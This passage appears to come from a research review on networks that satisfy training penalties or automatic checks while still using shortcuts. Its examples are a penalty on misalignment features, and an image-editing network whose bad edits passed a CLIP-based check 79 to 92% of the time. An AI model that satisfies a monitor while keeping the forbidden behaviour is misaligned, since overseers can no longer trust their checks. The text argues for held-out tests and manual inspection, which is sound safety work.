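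Ustaomeroglu and Qu's penalty on misalignment features may have had a similar gap, since a developer who watched only those features could have missed the misbehaviour when it returned. Alavi found a simpler version of this problem in images, where a network that learned to propose edits painted over the object itself. The CLIP-based check meant to reject such edits accepted 79 to 92% of them.

These experiments are a good reason to keep one test out of training, though they don't show how often a trained model satisfies a penalty while still using the shortcut. Alavi's method includes inspecting a random sample of the edits that passed the automatic check. With the watermarked birds, this inspection exposed a type of edit that swapped the bird, and all 50 sampled edits of that type were bad. Without the inspection, worst-group accuracy fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. For the digits with grey squares,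 the separate test measured accuracy when the squares had random shades. Accuracy returned to normal, which is better evidence that the network had stopped using the squares than its small gradients are, because it was trained to have small gradients.
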